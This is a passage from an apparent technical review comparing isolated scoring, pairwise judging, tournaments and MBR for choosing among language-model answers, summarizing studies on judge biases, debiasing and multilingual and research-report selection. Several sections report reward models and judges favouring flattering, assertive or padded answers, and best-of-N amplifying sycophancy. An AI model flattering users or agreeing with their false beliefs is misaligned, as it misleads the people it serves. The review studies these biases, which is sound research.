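The dependence is more direct when a judge reads several answers at once. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama-3 models rank three answers to the same prompt, then replaced one of the three. The models reversed their ranking of the other two in 7.1% to 10.5% of cases when the replaced answer came last in the judging prompt, and in 13.5% to 17.0% when it came first.

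Independence guarantees consistency, not accuracy. A reward model that adds two points to every flattering answer does so in every pool.

### What a second answer in view can change

To show how comparison can mislead a judge, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an interviewer who, choosing between two engineers, favours the more fluent speaker, although the other may have better technical skills. The paper also cites psychological studies from the 1970s in which people simplified complex choices by looking at only a few features.

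The analogy suggests that a language-model judge grading one answer has only the instructions to measure it against, while a judge comparing two answers can base its verdict on any visible difference between them. If both answers follow the instructions equally well, the remaining differences are often in length, tone or confidence.

This account fits Yagubyan's finding that judges pick a winner even between answers they score almost equally in isolation, though the finding doesn't show which features decide the choice.

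### Planted features

Tripathi and colleagues tested this by adding irrelevant features to answers. They used four open models as judges: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Llama 3.3 (70 billion), and two sizes of Qwen2.5 (3 and 72 billion). In isolated scoring, the judge rated an answer from 1 to 7. In pairwise judging, it compared two answers in both orders and could declare a tie.

One dataset had 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three rules, then rewrote it to sound more assertive, wordier or more obliging. Each judge had instructions to assess only the formatting, so the original and the rewrite should have tied. Isolated scores tied on 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge, while pairwise verdicts tied on only 2% to 7% and tended to favour the rewrite.

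Another test used pairs of answers to MT-Bench prompts. The researchers recorded which answer each judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer in one of the same three styles, and ran the judge again. The rewrite turned the loser into the winner in about 35% of pairwise verdicts, compared with 9% under isolated scoring. The three styles had almost the same effect, and the large judges were no more robust than the small ones.

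These flips are not all mistakes. MT-Bench has no answer key for most of its questions, and a rewrite by a strong model may improve an answer. The lack of ties in the formatting test is also less serious for selection than it looks, because returning the more assertive of two equally good answers doesn't make the result worse. A planted feature does harm when it outweighs a real difference in quality.

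Tripathi and colleagues also looked for that by having GPT-4 write answers that broke one, two or all three formatting rules, and making only these bad answers more assertive. With the two largest judges, pairwise accuracy dropped sharply when the bad answer broke one or two rules. Isolated scoring stayed about as accurate as before. This is the study's best evidence for isolated scoring, because a program had checked which answer was better.

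Robust scores can still be inaccurate. In a last experiment, the researchers ranked the six models whose answers make up the MT-Bench data and made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models rose sharply in the ranking based on pairwise verdicts and much less in the one based on isolated scores. But the isolated scores had originally put GPT-4 in the bottom three, which is hard to believe in a field that included Alpaca-13B and other much weaker models.

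### Answers that look better than they are

Jeong and colleagues had compared the two formats a year earlier on two existing datasets. MT-Bench supplied 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary pairs of answers. LLMBar-Adversarial has 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. For isolated scoring on LLMBar, the judge graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, which prevents most ties.

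The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict, in per cent. Jeong and colleagues propose PREPAIR as a remedy. They give two different pairwise figures for Llama-3.1-8B on LLMBar, 48.6% and 61.4%, so the table omits that judge.

| Judge | LLMBar, isolated | LLMBar, pairwise | LLMBar, PREPAIR | MT-Bench, isolated | MT-Bench, pairwise | MT-Bench, PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
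| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

On the deceptive pairs, isolated scoring was more accurate than comparison with every judge in the table. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance when comparing answers, and with such a judge, a knockout tournament gets worse as the pool grows. The advantage of isolated scoring shrinks as judges improve, from 16 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to less than two points (six pairs) with GPT-4o.

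On ordinary pairs the result reversed, and pairwise judging did better. Ties explain only part of this, because the isolated grades on MT-Bench were whole numbers. Pairwise judging still led by 4 to 12 points on 358 chat pairs where the researchers averaged the grades, weighted by probability.

The judge often noticed the flaw and then ignored it. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that led to a wrong pairwise verdict, and 64 of them correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer. PREPAIR tries to make use of those observations:

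1. The judge reads each answer alone and writes a critique of it.
2. The judge then reads both answers and both critiques, and picks a winner.

One LLMBar prompt asks for an example of artificial intelligence. One answer lists applications in medicine, finance and transport, and the other describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. An ordinary pairwise judge that wrote out its reasoning picked the list for its broader coverage. With PREPAIR, the critique of the list pointed out that the prompt had asked for one example, and the judge chose the vacuum cleaner.

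Writing the critiques before the comparison helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its accuracy on LLMBar was 54.2% with PREPAIR, against 37.6% when it wrote separate critiques with both answers in view. GPT-4o did equally well either way. The critiques add only modest computation in a tournament, since a selector can store and reuse each one. A pool of 16 answers needs 16 critiques for its 120 possible pairs.

### A cleaner comparison of the same judges

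In both experiments, the pairwise judge saw a second answer and also gave a verdict instead of a grade. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* includes a comparison that changes only whether the judge sees a second answer. Four judges graded answers from 1 to 9, either one at a time or two in the same prompt, without written reasoning. Each answer's score was the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. The test pairs came from RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. Its Chat Hard part draws mostly on LLMBar, while its Chat part contains ordinary pairs.

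| Judge | Chat Hard, one at a time | Chat Hard, two together | Chat, one at a time | Chat, two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 70.8 | 94.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.8 | 45.0 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.1 | 39.3 | 82.1 | 91.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 54.4 | 43.0 | 92.2 | 93.0 |

Seeing a second answer lowered every judge's accuracy on the deceptive pairs by 9 to 14 points, but never lowered it on the ordinary pairs. GPT-4o did not lose accuracy when it had to name the better answer instead of grading both, and its accuracy on Chat Hard rose to 79.4%. The output format therefore matters too, at least for a strong judge.

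Comparison is sometimes harder to manipulate than isolated scoring. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) found this for short phrases designed to raise any answer's rating.

No 2026 study seems to directly replicate either main experiment. Both used judges that are now about two years old or older, and on LLMBar the gap had nearly closed for the best of them, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

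### From prompted judges to trained reward models

Neither Tripathi and colleagues nor Jeong and colleagues tested a reward model that outputs a score directly. The nearest case is Prometheus-2-7B, a language model trained to write evaluations. On LLMBar, it agreed with people on 48.9% of pairs when it scored answers in isolation and 39.2% when it compared them, the same pattern as the prompted judges. Both studies tested misleading features only on pairs of answers, so their results can't show what happens to best-of-N as N grows from 4 to 64.

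Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained isolated and pairwise models on the same preference data in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, and their results suggest that the pattern doesn't carry over automatically. With standard training, the pairwise version was more accurate on Chat Hard for two of three base models: 63.6% against 58.9% with Gemma-2-9B, and 52.9% against 46.3% with Qwen2.5-7B. With the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, the isolated version led by 38.3% to 33.3%. At 46.3%, the isolated Qwen2.5-7B model gave the deceptive answer the higher score more often than not, even though it scored each answer separately.

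Scoring each answer alone can still be misled, partly because reward models learn from comparisons. If annotators prefer confident or flattering answers when they see two side by side, training builds that preference into the score. Isolated scoring avoids only the distractions that arise during judging. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested reward models whose training data favoured flattering answers. A standard Bradley-Terry model was generally the least accurate, particularly when the data contained many such examples.

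Prompted graders are also a poor stand-in for reward models in the other direction. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models and graders on pools of four answers written in different styles, with a prompt that made one style the right choice. The best picked the right answer 49.3% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to grade each answer alone, was right 20.0% of the time, below the 25% expected from chance because a tie for first place counts as a failure. When it saw all four answers together, it was right 36.8% of the time. Style is an artefact only when the user doesn't care about it, so a reward model that ignored tone completely would fail on a request for a casual explanation.

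### The biases of reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured artefacts in five reward models, four of which were close to the best available.

The test for length bias used correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. A language model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution equally often whether or not it is padded. The oldest reward model hardly distinguished correct from incorrect solutions at normal lengths, but strongly favoured the correct ones when they were padded. Several newer models, which had been trained not to reward length, had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

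Confidence had a larger effect. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge.

To test for flattery, the researchers used questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. With the suggestion added, the models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The best model on this test, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, also had the best average pairwise accuracy in Zhou and Li's main results.

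The scores also correlated with how typical an answer's wording was of a particular language model. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings of reward model and language model. This probably matters most when the answers come from several language models, because the selector may then favour a familiar style.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) identifies the number of paragraphs as another feature that can affect a score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes evidence that flattery and length exploit nearly the same internal features of a reward model, and that a generator trained to exploit one also increases the other. Correcting one bias can therefore push a generator or a selector towards a related one, which makes such biases hard to treat one at a time.

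### One judgement and a search through many

A flip rate or a bias on test pairs measures how susceptible a selector is to misleading features in a single judgement. Best-of-N adds a second risk because it picks the highest-scoring answer in the pool, and a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that the reward model overrates.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an exact formula for the effect. Let g be 1 for an answer with some flaw, such as agreement with a user's false belief, and 0 otherwise. As before, let u be the share of the generator's answers that score below a given answer.

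1. Best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by N × u^(N−1).
2. The share of returned answers with the flaw is therefore the average of g × N × u^(N−1) over the generator's ordinary answers.
3. The factor N × u^(N−1) averages 1, so subtracting the original share of flawed answers leaves a covariance:

change in the flawed share = N × Cov(g, u^(N−1))

The covariance is positive when flawed answers are more common where u^(N−1) is large. At N = 2, its sign depends on the average rank of flawed answers. At N = 64, it depends almost entirely on how common they are in the top few per cent, because u^63 is close to zero everywhere else.

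In this invented example, 10% of a generator's answers flatter the user, and flattery has no effect on quality. Each row of the table gives, for a different reward model, the chance that an answer at rank u is flattering. The last three columns show how often best-of-N returns a flattering answer.

| Chance of flattery at rank u | Flattering answer outscores another | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
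| u⁹ | 95% | 31% | 64% | 88% |
| 0.2u | 69% | 16% | 19% | 20% |
| 1.2u²(1 − u) | 61% | 11% | 6% | 2% |

The last two reward models look similar in a test on single pairs. With 64 candidates, the first selects flattering answers twice as often as the generator produces them, while the one in the bottom row almost never selects them. It scores flattering answers above average but rarely gives them the highest scores, so a larger pool filters them out.

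A knockout can produce a different result from best-of-N even when the bias in a single judgement is the same. Suppose a pairwise judge prefers flattering answers at the rates in the second column, with each verdict independent of the others. By the recurrence for knockouts, the share of flattering winners at N = 64 would be 99%, 46% and 28%. The same mild preference applies in every round, so its effect accumulates even in the case where best-of-N nearly eliminates it. This happens because the verdicts are independent. If they all reflected one hidden score, the knockout would return the same answer as best-of-N with that score.

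The 35% and 9% flip rates therefore don't show how the two selectors rank at large N. Ranking them would require measuring how often the planted feature appears among the final winners as the pool grows.

Shapira and colleagues found that reward models prefer agreeing with the user to correcting them on a nontrivial share of prompts that contain false beliefs. They also note that the size of the shift depends on the generator. If a generator never agrees with a particular false belief, no reward model can select that agreement, however highly it would score it.

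Fein and colleagues provide one of the few measurements in real pools, with 64 candidates per prompt. They found a weak link between length and score, with an average absolute correlation within a prompt of 0.10 on AlpacaEval prompts and 0.08 on GSM8K. This may be because a generator's own answers to one question differ less in length than test pairs that researchers padded on purpose.

### Reducing a reward model's biases

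Fein and colleagues then removed most of the link without retraining. They computed the average internal state of the reward model for long answers and for short ones, and took the difference as a direction d of length 1. For any new answer with internal state h, the corrected state is

h′ = h − (d · h) d

The reward model computes its score from h′, which has no component along d. On GSM8K, the score's average correlation with length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but best-of-64 accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same method reduced the bias against hedged answers but did not work for flattery, because weakening agreement with wrong suggestions also weakened agreement with right ones.

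Srivastava and colleagues changed the training data instead. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash identify what makes an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrite answers to be better or worse in just that respect. They also attached pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labelled each pair a tie. Both answers are useless there, so a reward model that still prefers one of them must be relying on something other than relevance. With p for the Bradley-Terry probability that the first answer beats the second, the training loss for a tie is

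loss = −½ (log p + log(1 − p))

which is smallest when the scores are equal. The method needs no list of artefacts to avoid. With Gemma-2-9B as the base, it raised the isolated model's accuracy on Chat Hard from 58.9% to 65.8%, and the pairwise model's from 63.6% to 72.3%, so comparison kept its lead.

They also tested the method with different numbers of candidates. For 2,985 prompts, a robust and a standard reward model each chose from the same generator's answers, and GPT-4 compared their choices. The robust model won 28.1% of comparisons and lost 13.9% at N = 4, and won 44.8% and lost 21.9% at N = 32, with ties on the rest. The margin grew because ties became rarer. Among comparisons with a winner, the robust model won 67% at both sizes. GPT-4's verdicts may reflect some of the biases the training was meant to remove.

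### What comparison catches

Comparison can also reveal real differences that an isolated grader misses. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Grading each answer separately from 0 to 100, GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of pairs. It declared a tie in only 3.9% when it saw both answers together.

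Landesberg then looked at the 3,662 pairs where the isolated grades tied but the reference scores differed. When comparing the two answers, GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with 78.5% accuracy. Over all 7,000 pairs, recovery rose from 21.1% with isolated grades to 61.2% with comparisons. The 7,000 include 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which raise both recovery figures.

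Not declaring ties is an advantage for comparison when one answer is better than the other. Isolated scoring that gives both the same score leaves the choice to chance, while comparison can pick the better one. The lack of ties looks like a defect when two answers are equal by design, but choosing either one then does no harm. Comparison loses its advantage when a misleading feature favors the worse answer often enough, as it does by design in LLMBar.

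Comparison's advantage also shrank or vanished with four candidates. In a full round robin on 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% with comparison and 26.2% with isolated grades. In another on 40 prompts, GPT-5's recovery was 68.6% with comparison and 79.8% with isolated grades. Comparison led by 51.3% to 20.7% in an analysis of 3,741 prompts with GPT-5, but almost none of those prompts had verdicts for all six pairs. The round robins are more complete but much smaller than that analysis, so neither kind of evidence is conclusive.

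A developer can also use comparison in training but not in judging. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) trains a small judge on single-answer examples and on a pair made from each one. The trained judge then evaluates one answer at a time. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 90.4, 2.5 points higher than after training on single answers alone.

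## Comparisons on open-ended writing, instructions and translation

Researchers compare selectors by running them on the same candidates and assessing the answers each one returns, because tests on pairs of answers can't show which selector chooses best from a real pool. Essays, advice and translations rarely have an answer key, so the assessor is usually another model, the *evaluator*. Evaluators make mistakes, and a selector that makes the same mistakes is rated better than it should be.

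### Evaluators that share a selector's mistakes

The normal-error model gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Suppose quality has variance 1, and selectors X and Y each score candidates with an independent error of variance 1. Both return answers with the same expected quality, m(N)/√2. Now suppose that part of X's error, with variance t², also appears in the evaluator's scores, perhaps because both overrate long answers. Among candidates that X scores at u, quality averages u/2 and the shared error averages t²u/2. The evaluator counts both, so for X

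measured gain = (1 + t²) × true gain

while Y's measured gain equals its true gain. At N = 5, the true gain is 0.82 for both. If X shares half of its error variance with the evaluator, its measured gain is 1.23, and X looks 50% better than Y. Testing more prompts doesn't correct this, and the gap widens as the pool grows.

A selector and an evaluator may make the same mistakes because they judge in the same format, were trained on the same data or belong to the same model family. The translation experiments of Kovacs and colleagues illustrate this risk, since a second metric gave high scores to selected translations that human raters found no better than greedy ones.

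### Five candidates in seven languages

Khairi, D’souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Life Gives You Samples*, tested selectors in English, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Aya Expanse and Qwen3, answered 250 demanding prompts in each language. For each prompt, the selectors chose from four random samples and the greedy answer. GPT-4o then compared the selected answer with the greedy one.

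The reward model had 70 billion parameters and was trained to output scores. For judge-based MBR, Command A, a 111-billion-parameter general model from Cohere, compared every candidate with every other. Despite its name, this selector works much like a round robin, because the judge compares the quality of two answers instead of measuring their similarity. Similarity MBR counted the two-token sequences that candidates shared.

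The table shows the gain over greedy answers in percentage points. The last two columns average the published results for each generator over all seven languages.

| Selector, N = 5 | English | Other six languages | Aya Expanse | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability under the generator | −7.4 | −4.6 | −6.2 | −3.8 |
| Similarity MBR | 5.6 | about 0 | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| Reward-model best-of-N | 6.4 | 7.0 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
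| Judge-based MBR | 7.2 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.4 |

Judge-based MBR led the reward model by about one point, which is too small a lead to show which is better. With 250 prompts, the figure for a single language can be off by several points by chance. There was also a large difference between generators that can't be seen in the averages. The reward model did better on Aya Expanse's answers, while judge-based MBR did better on Qwen3's.

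Similarity MBR helped only in English. Khairi and colleagues suspect that candidates in the other languages vary too much in quality for the most typical one to be a good choice.

The evaluator had something in common with both leading selectors. It compared answers in pairs, as judge-based MBR does, and the reward model had been trained on preference pairs in which GPT-4o rated how much better one answer was than the other. The experiment therefore can't show which selector people would prefer.

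It also can't show the effect of scoring each answer in isolation, because the isolated scorer and the judge were different models with different training. Khairi and colleagues tried Command A as an isolated grader but dropped it because it gave all the answers similarly high scores.

### A checklist and evidence from another language

Khairi and colleagues proposed two more selectors that use Command A. In *checklist selection*, the judge uses a single call to write a list of criteria for the prompt, read all five candidates together and pick one. In early tests, the checklist raised the gain in other languages from 5.3 to 7.1 points but lowered it in English from 9.0 to 6.8.

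*Cross-lingual MBR* adds three answers in another language to the evidence set. The generator writes them in English, or in Chinese if the prompt is in English. These answers can't be selected, but the judge compares every candidate with them. For prompts in languages other than English, three extra answers in English gave an average gain of 12.9 points, compared with 9.7 for three more answers in the prompt's own language. The candidates were the same in both cases, so the larger gain must have come from better evidence.

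The final tests used new prompts. In one, GPT-4o compared the selected answers with answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a stronger model, instead of with the greedy answers. In another, the generators translated English texts into the other six languages, and the metric XCOMET-XL scored the selected translations against human translations. The table shows the improvement over greedy output, averaged over the two generators.

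| Selector, N = 5 | Against greedy, English | Against greedy, other languages | Against Gemini, English | Against Gemini, other languages | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model best-of-N | 10.8 | 11.1 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Checklist selection | 11.0 | 12.8 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| Cross-lingual MBR | 12.8 | 12.5 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 0.6 |

The reward model came last in both comparisons with greedy answers but first in translation and in the English comparison with Gemini. One likely reason is that every pool included the greedy answer, so the judge in cross-lingual MBR had already compared each candidate with it, and the evaluation then repeated that comparison. Comparing the answers with Gemini's removes this overlap.

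The translation comparison doesn't use the pairwise format either, but it also changes the task, so the reward model may simply be better at judging translations. XCOMET-XL is itself a trained metric, and nobody rated these translations by hand.

When Command A both wrote the candidates and chose among them, checklist selection gained 9.0 points over greedy answers, cross-lingual MBR 8.3 and the reward model 4.5. This result again depends on comparisons with the greedy answer.

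### From five candidates to a hundred

Khairi and colleagues also tested larger pools, of up to 20 candidates, for Aya Expanse in French, Japanese and Russian. Most of the improvement came within the first three to five candidates, and gains flattened beyond about ten. Results were uneven across languages, and some selectors did worse than greedy decoding at certain pool sizes.

The reward model improved most reliably as the pool grew. Khairi and colleagues suggest this is because it scores each answer in isolation, while artefacts in the answers can mislead a judge that reads several together. Their explanation fits the experiments with planted features, but they did not test it here. The reward model's specialised training and its link to GPT-4o could also explain the result.

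When quality was measured by the reward model's own score instead, the curve kept rising up to N = 40. This alone doesn't show that the outputs improved, because adding candidates to a pool can't lower its top score.

Gupta and Srikumar (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation*, extended the pool to 100 candidates. They used six generators with 8 to 72 billion parameters and two trained reward models with 2 and 8 billion. Gemini 2.0 Flash compared each selected answer with a single random sample. On conversational prompts in nine languages, the gains were clear by N = 5 and began to level off around N = 25.

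At N = 100, the smaller reward model's selections led by more than 20 points (wins minus losses) for every generator, and by more than 35 for the two Llama 3 generators. This model was trained only on English preferences, but it also helped in other languages. The larger reward model brought almost no gain with Qwen2.5-72B's answers. The evaluator compared answers in pairs, so its format did not favor isolated scoring. However, Gupta and Srikumar did not test pairwise judging or MBR as selection methods, so their results show that isolated scoring can remain effective up to N = 100, but not that it does so better than the alternatives.

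They also tried choosing the text with the lowest perplexity, the one most predictable to a language model. This method scores each text on its own, without the prompt. It worked on conversational prompts, where fluent answers tend to be good. On prompts that mostly needed mathematics or programming, it did not improve the answers, and in some cases they got worse as the pool of candidates grew.

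### Other candidates as reference answers

A language-model judge often grades more accurately when it has a good reference answer. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) applied this to MBR by having a judge grade each candidate against every other candidate in turn as the reference, then averaging each candidate's grades. For best-of-N, they used the same judge without a reference.

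Five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, generated 30 answers to each prompt. GPT-4o evaluated the selected answers. On AlpacaEval, it compared them with GPT-4's answers to 805 prompts, and the win rate was corrected for length. On MT-Bench, it scored each answer on its own from 1 to 10.

With Prometheus-2-7B as the judge, MBR raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 3.6 points over greedy answers, while best-of-N raised it by 1.7. The next table shows the average gains in MT-Bench grades with six judges.

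| Judge | Best-of-N, no reference | MBR, other candidates as references |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| JudgeLM-7B | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| JudgeLM-33B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.06 | 0.41 |

MBR did better than best-of-N with every judge. The MT-Bench evaluator scored one answer at a time without a reference, which is closer to how the best-of-N grader worked, so a shared format can't explain MBR's advantage. The judges also didn't simply reproduce GPT-4o's preferences, since the rank correlation between the MBR scores and GPT-4o's own grades for Llama-3-8B's answers was only 0.05 to 0.14, depending on the judge.

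MBR's advantage may come more from averaging grades than from using references. With 30 candidates, MBR averages about 30 grades per answer, while best-of-N uses one. Averaging breaks most of the ties between coarse grades, and Wu and colleagues suggest that it also reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Separating the two explanations would require grading each answer 30 times without a reference and averaging the results.

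Best-of-N with Starling-RM-7B, a trained reward model that scores answers on a continuous scale, gained 0.34 on MT-Bench, slightly more than MBR with Prometheus-2-7B. MBR with Llama-3-70B, a much larger model, did better than both. The poor results for isolated scoring in the table therefore apply to prompted or coarse graders, not to best-of-N in general.

MBR can also work without a judge. With ROUGE, a word-overlap measure, as the utility function, it raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 1.3 points. With BERTScore, the gain was 1.5 points, close to the 1.7 for best-of-N with Prometheus. One embedding model lowered the win rate by 1.4 points, and its MBR selections were unusually long. These similarity measures don't use the prompt, so the gains from ROUGE and BERTScore suggest that typical answers from these generators were often good.

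Choosing the most typical answer in a single step worked less well than averaging scores, as MBR does. Wu and colleagues put all 30 answers from two Llama 3.1 generators into one prompt and asked the generator to pick the most consistent one. This raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 2.35 points, compared with 4.85 for MBR with Prometheus.

The only curve over pool size is for Llama-2-70B on AlpacaEval, where scores for both MBR and best-of-N rose as candidates were added and levelled off at about 20. Raising the sampling temperature made the candidates more varied, which helped at first, but results fell quickly above 1.0 as the candidates themselves became worse. MBR helped more on writing tasks than on reasoning tasks.

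### Agreement across prompts and choices within one

Developers often check a grader by correlating its scores with reference ratings over a whole dataset. That correlation can be fairly high even if the grader chooses poorly among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg measured both the correlation and the quality of these choices for GPT-5 on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, and GPT-5 graded each answer on its own from 0 to 100.

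The correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within a prompt. Selecting by GPT-5's grades picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice. Recovery was 21.0%.

To see why the two correlations differ, split every score into the prompt's average and the answer's deviation from that average. Answers to some prompts are all good or all poor, so a grader can agree with the reference about which prompts went well without knowing which answer is best. Deviations within prompts made up 26% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 19% in the reference scores. Their contribution to the overall correlation was therefore

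√(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 ≈ 0.06

The rest of the 0.47 came from differences between prompts, which have no effect on the choice among four answers to one prompt.

Including a deliberately bad answer for each prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the other four. A selector that scores well on a benchmark with obvious failures may be much weaker when all the candidates are reasonable.

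Ties made the choice harder, since two answers to the same prompt received equal grades 67% of the time. In a sample of 500 prompts, averaging five grades per answer reduced the share of pools with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose from 48.4% to 51.4%, so breaking ties solved only a small part of the problem.

Recovery varied widely among other prompted graders. On 500 prompts, it was 69.4% for GPT-5.2, 47.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, with within-prompt correlations of 0.70, 0.42 and 0.23. Differences between graders can therefore be larger than those between formats. Recovery may also be lower when one generator writes all four answers, as is usual in best-of-N. In a test of this with only 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 2.2%.

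GPT-5's large gain from direct comparison on matched pairs can't be explained by the judge and the references sharing a pairwise format, because the references were separate scores for each answer. Isolated grades did better in the 40-prompt round robin, but that result is a poor guide to the main set of 5,000 prompts, where GPT-5's isolated recovery was only about a quarter as high. None of these experiments used a trained reward model as the isolated scorer or compared the two formats with more than four candidates per prompt.

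### Research reports

Long documents make comparison harder because the judge has to consider several of them at once. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with reports by AI research agents, which search the web and write up what they find. Most reports were between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long. The test had 160 sets of two reports, 138 of three and 33 of four. Reports in the same set had similar lengths so that a selector couldn't rely on length.

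Language-model judges compared the reports in a set, while most of the trained reward models scored each report separately. The table shows the percentage of the time that some of them picked the best report.

| Selector | Two reports | Three reports | Four reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1, comparing | 91.9 | 60.1 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3, comparing | 80.0 | 62.3 | 54.5 |
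| Gemini-2.5-Flash, comparing | 81.9 | 91.3 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, comparing | 80.6 | 83.3 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model, isolated | 66.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, isolated | 68.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

GPT-4.1 was the best judge on pairs but fell below both of these reward models on larger sets. When only the best report counted as a success, its recovery dropped from 84% with two reports to 40% with three and 43% with four. The Llama reward model's recovery rose from 33% to 54% and then 64%. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3 also held up on larger sets, so reading several reports together doesn't always make a judge worse.

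Reward models score each report separately, so their accuracy helps show how hard the sets were. If the reports are equally hard to tell apart, a reward model should pick the best one less often as the set grows. The Llama reward model's accuracy didn't fall, which suggests that the larger sets were somewhat easier. If so, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 declined because they had to handle more reports at once, not because the choices were harder. The results for four reports are still very uncertain, because one set changes a score by three points.

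Liu and colleagues determined the correct choices by having models, mainly Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3-mini, apply detailed scoring criteria. Human reviewers then removed the sets where they completely disagreed with the result. This method avoided an evaluator that compares the same candidates in pairs, but Gemini-2.5-Flash may still have benefited from its similarity to Gemini-2.5-Pro.

### The work behind a report

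A polished report can hide a bad search or a misread source. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice such problems by inserting one specific flaw into a research agent's report or the record of its work. Two human annotators checked that the edited version contained the flaw and the original did not. The correct choice therefore follows from how the test was built and doesn't depend on an evaluator's taste.

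The main tests used prompted graders that scored each version separately. The best graders scored the original higher in 45.7% of cases with flawed reasoning, 54.5% with flawed tool use and 47.5% with flawed reports. Ties counted as failures, so a result below 50% doesn't mean a grader preferred the flawed versions.

Accuracy fell when the original had to outscore four to seven flawed versions instead of one, and it fell more for records of the agents' work than for finished reports. Some decline is unavoidable, since random ranking without ties would succeed half the time against one flawed version and a sixth of the time against five. Accuracy also fell when the judge scored each candidate separately, so the decline doesn't depend on seeing several at once.

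When GPT-5.4 assessed individual steps instead of the whole record, its accuracy on flawed reasoning rose from 37.1% to 55.7%. For reports, assessing separate passages raised accuracy from 38.0% to 55.3%. Judging the whole document worked better for detecting that a report had drifted off topic, which is hard to see in a single passage. Of the settings Wang and colleagues tried with commercial models, pairwise comparison with written reasoning gave the highest accuracies.

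## Comparisons on mathematics, proofs and other checkable tasks

When a task has an answer key, a test suite or an agreed marking scheme, researchers can score the selected answers without using another model to judge them. This avoids most of the problems that arise when an evaluator shares the selector's mistakes, but results still conflict. One study found that a grader scoring each answer separately beat every tournament, while another found that a tournament beat nearly every such grader.

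### Sixteen proofs per problem

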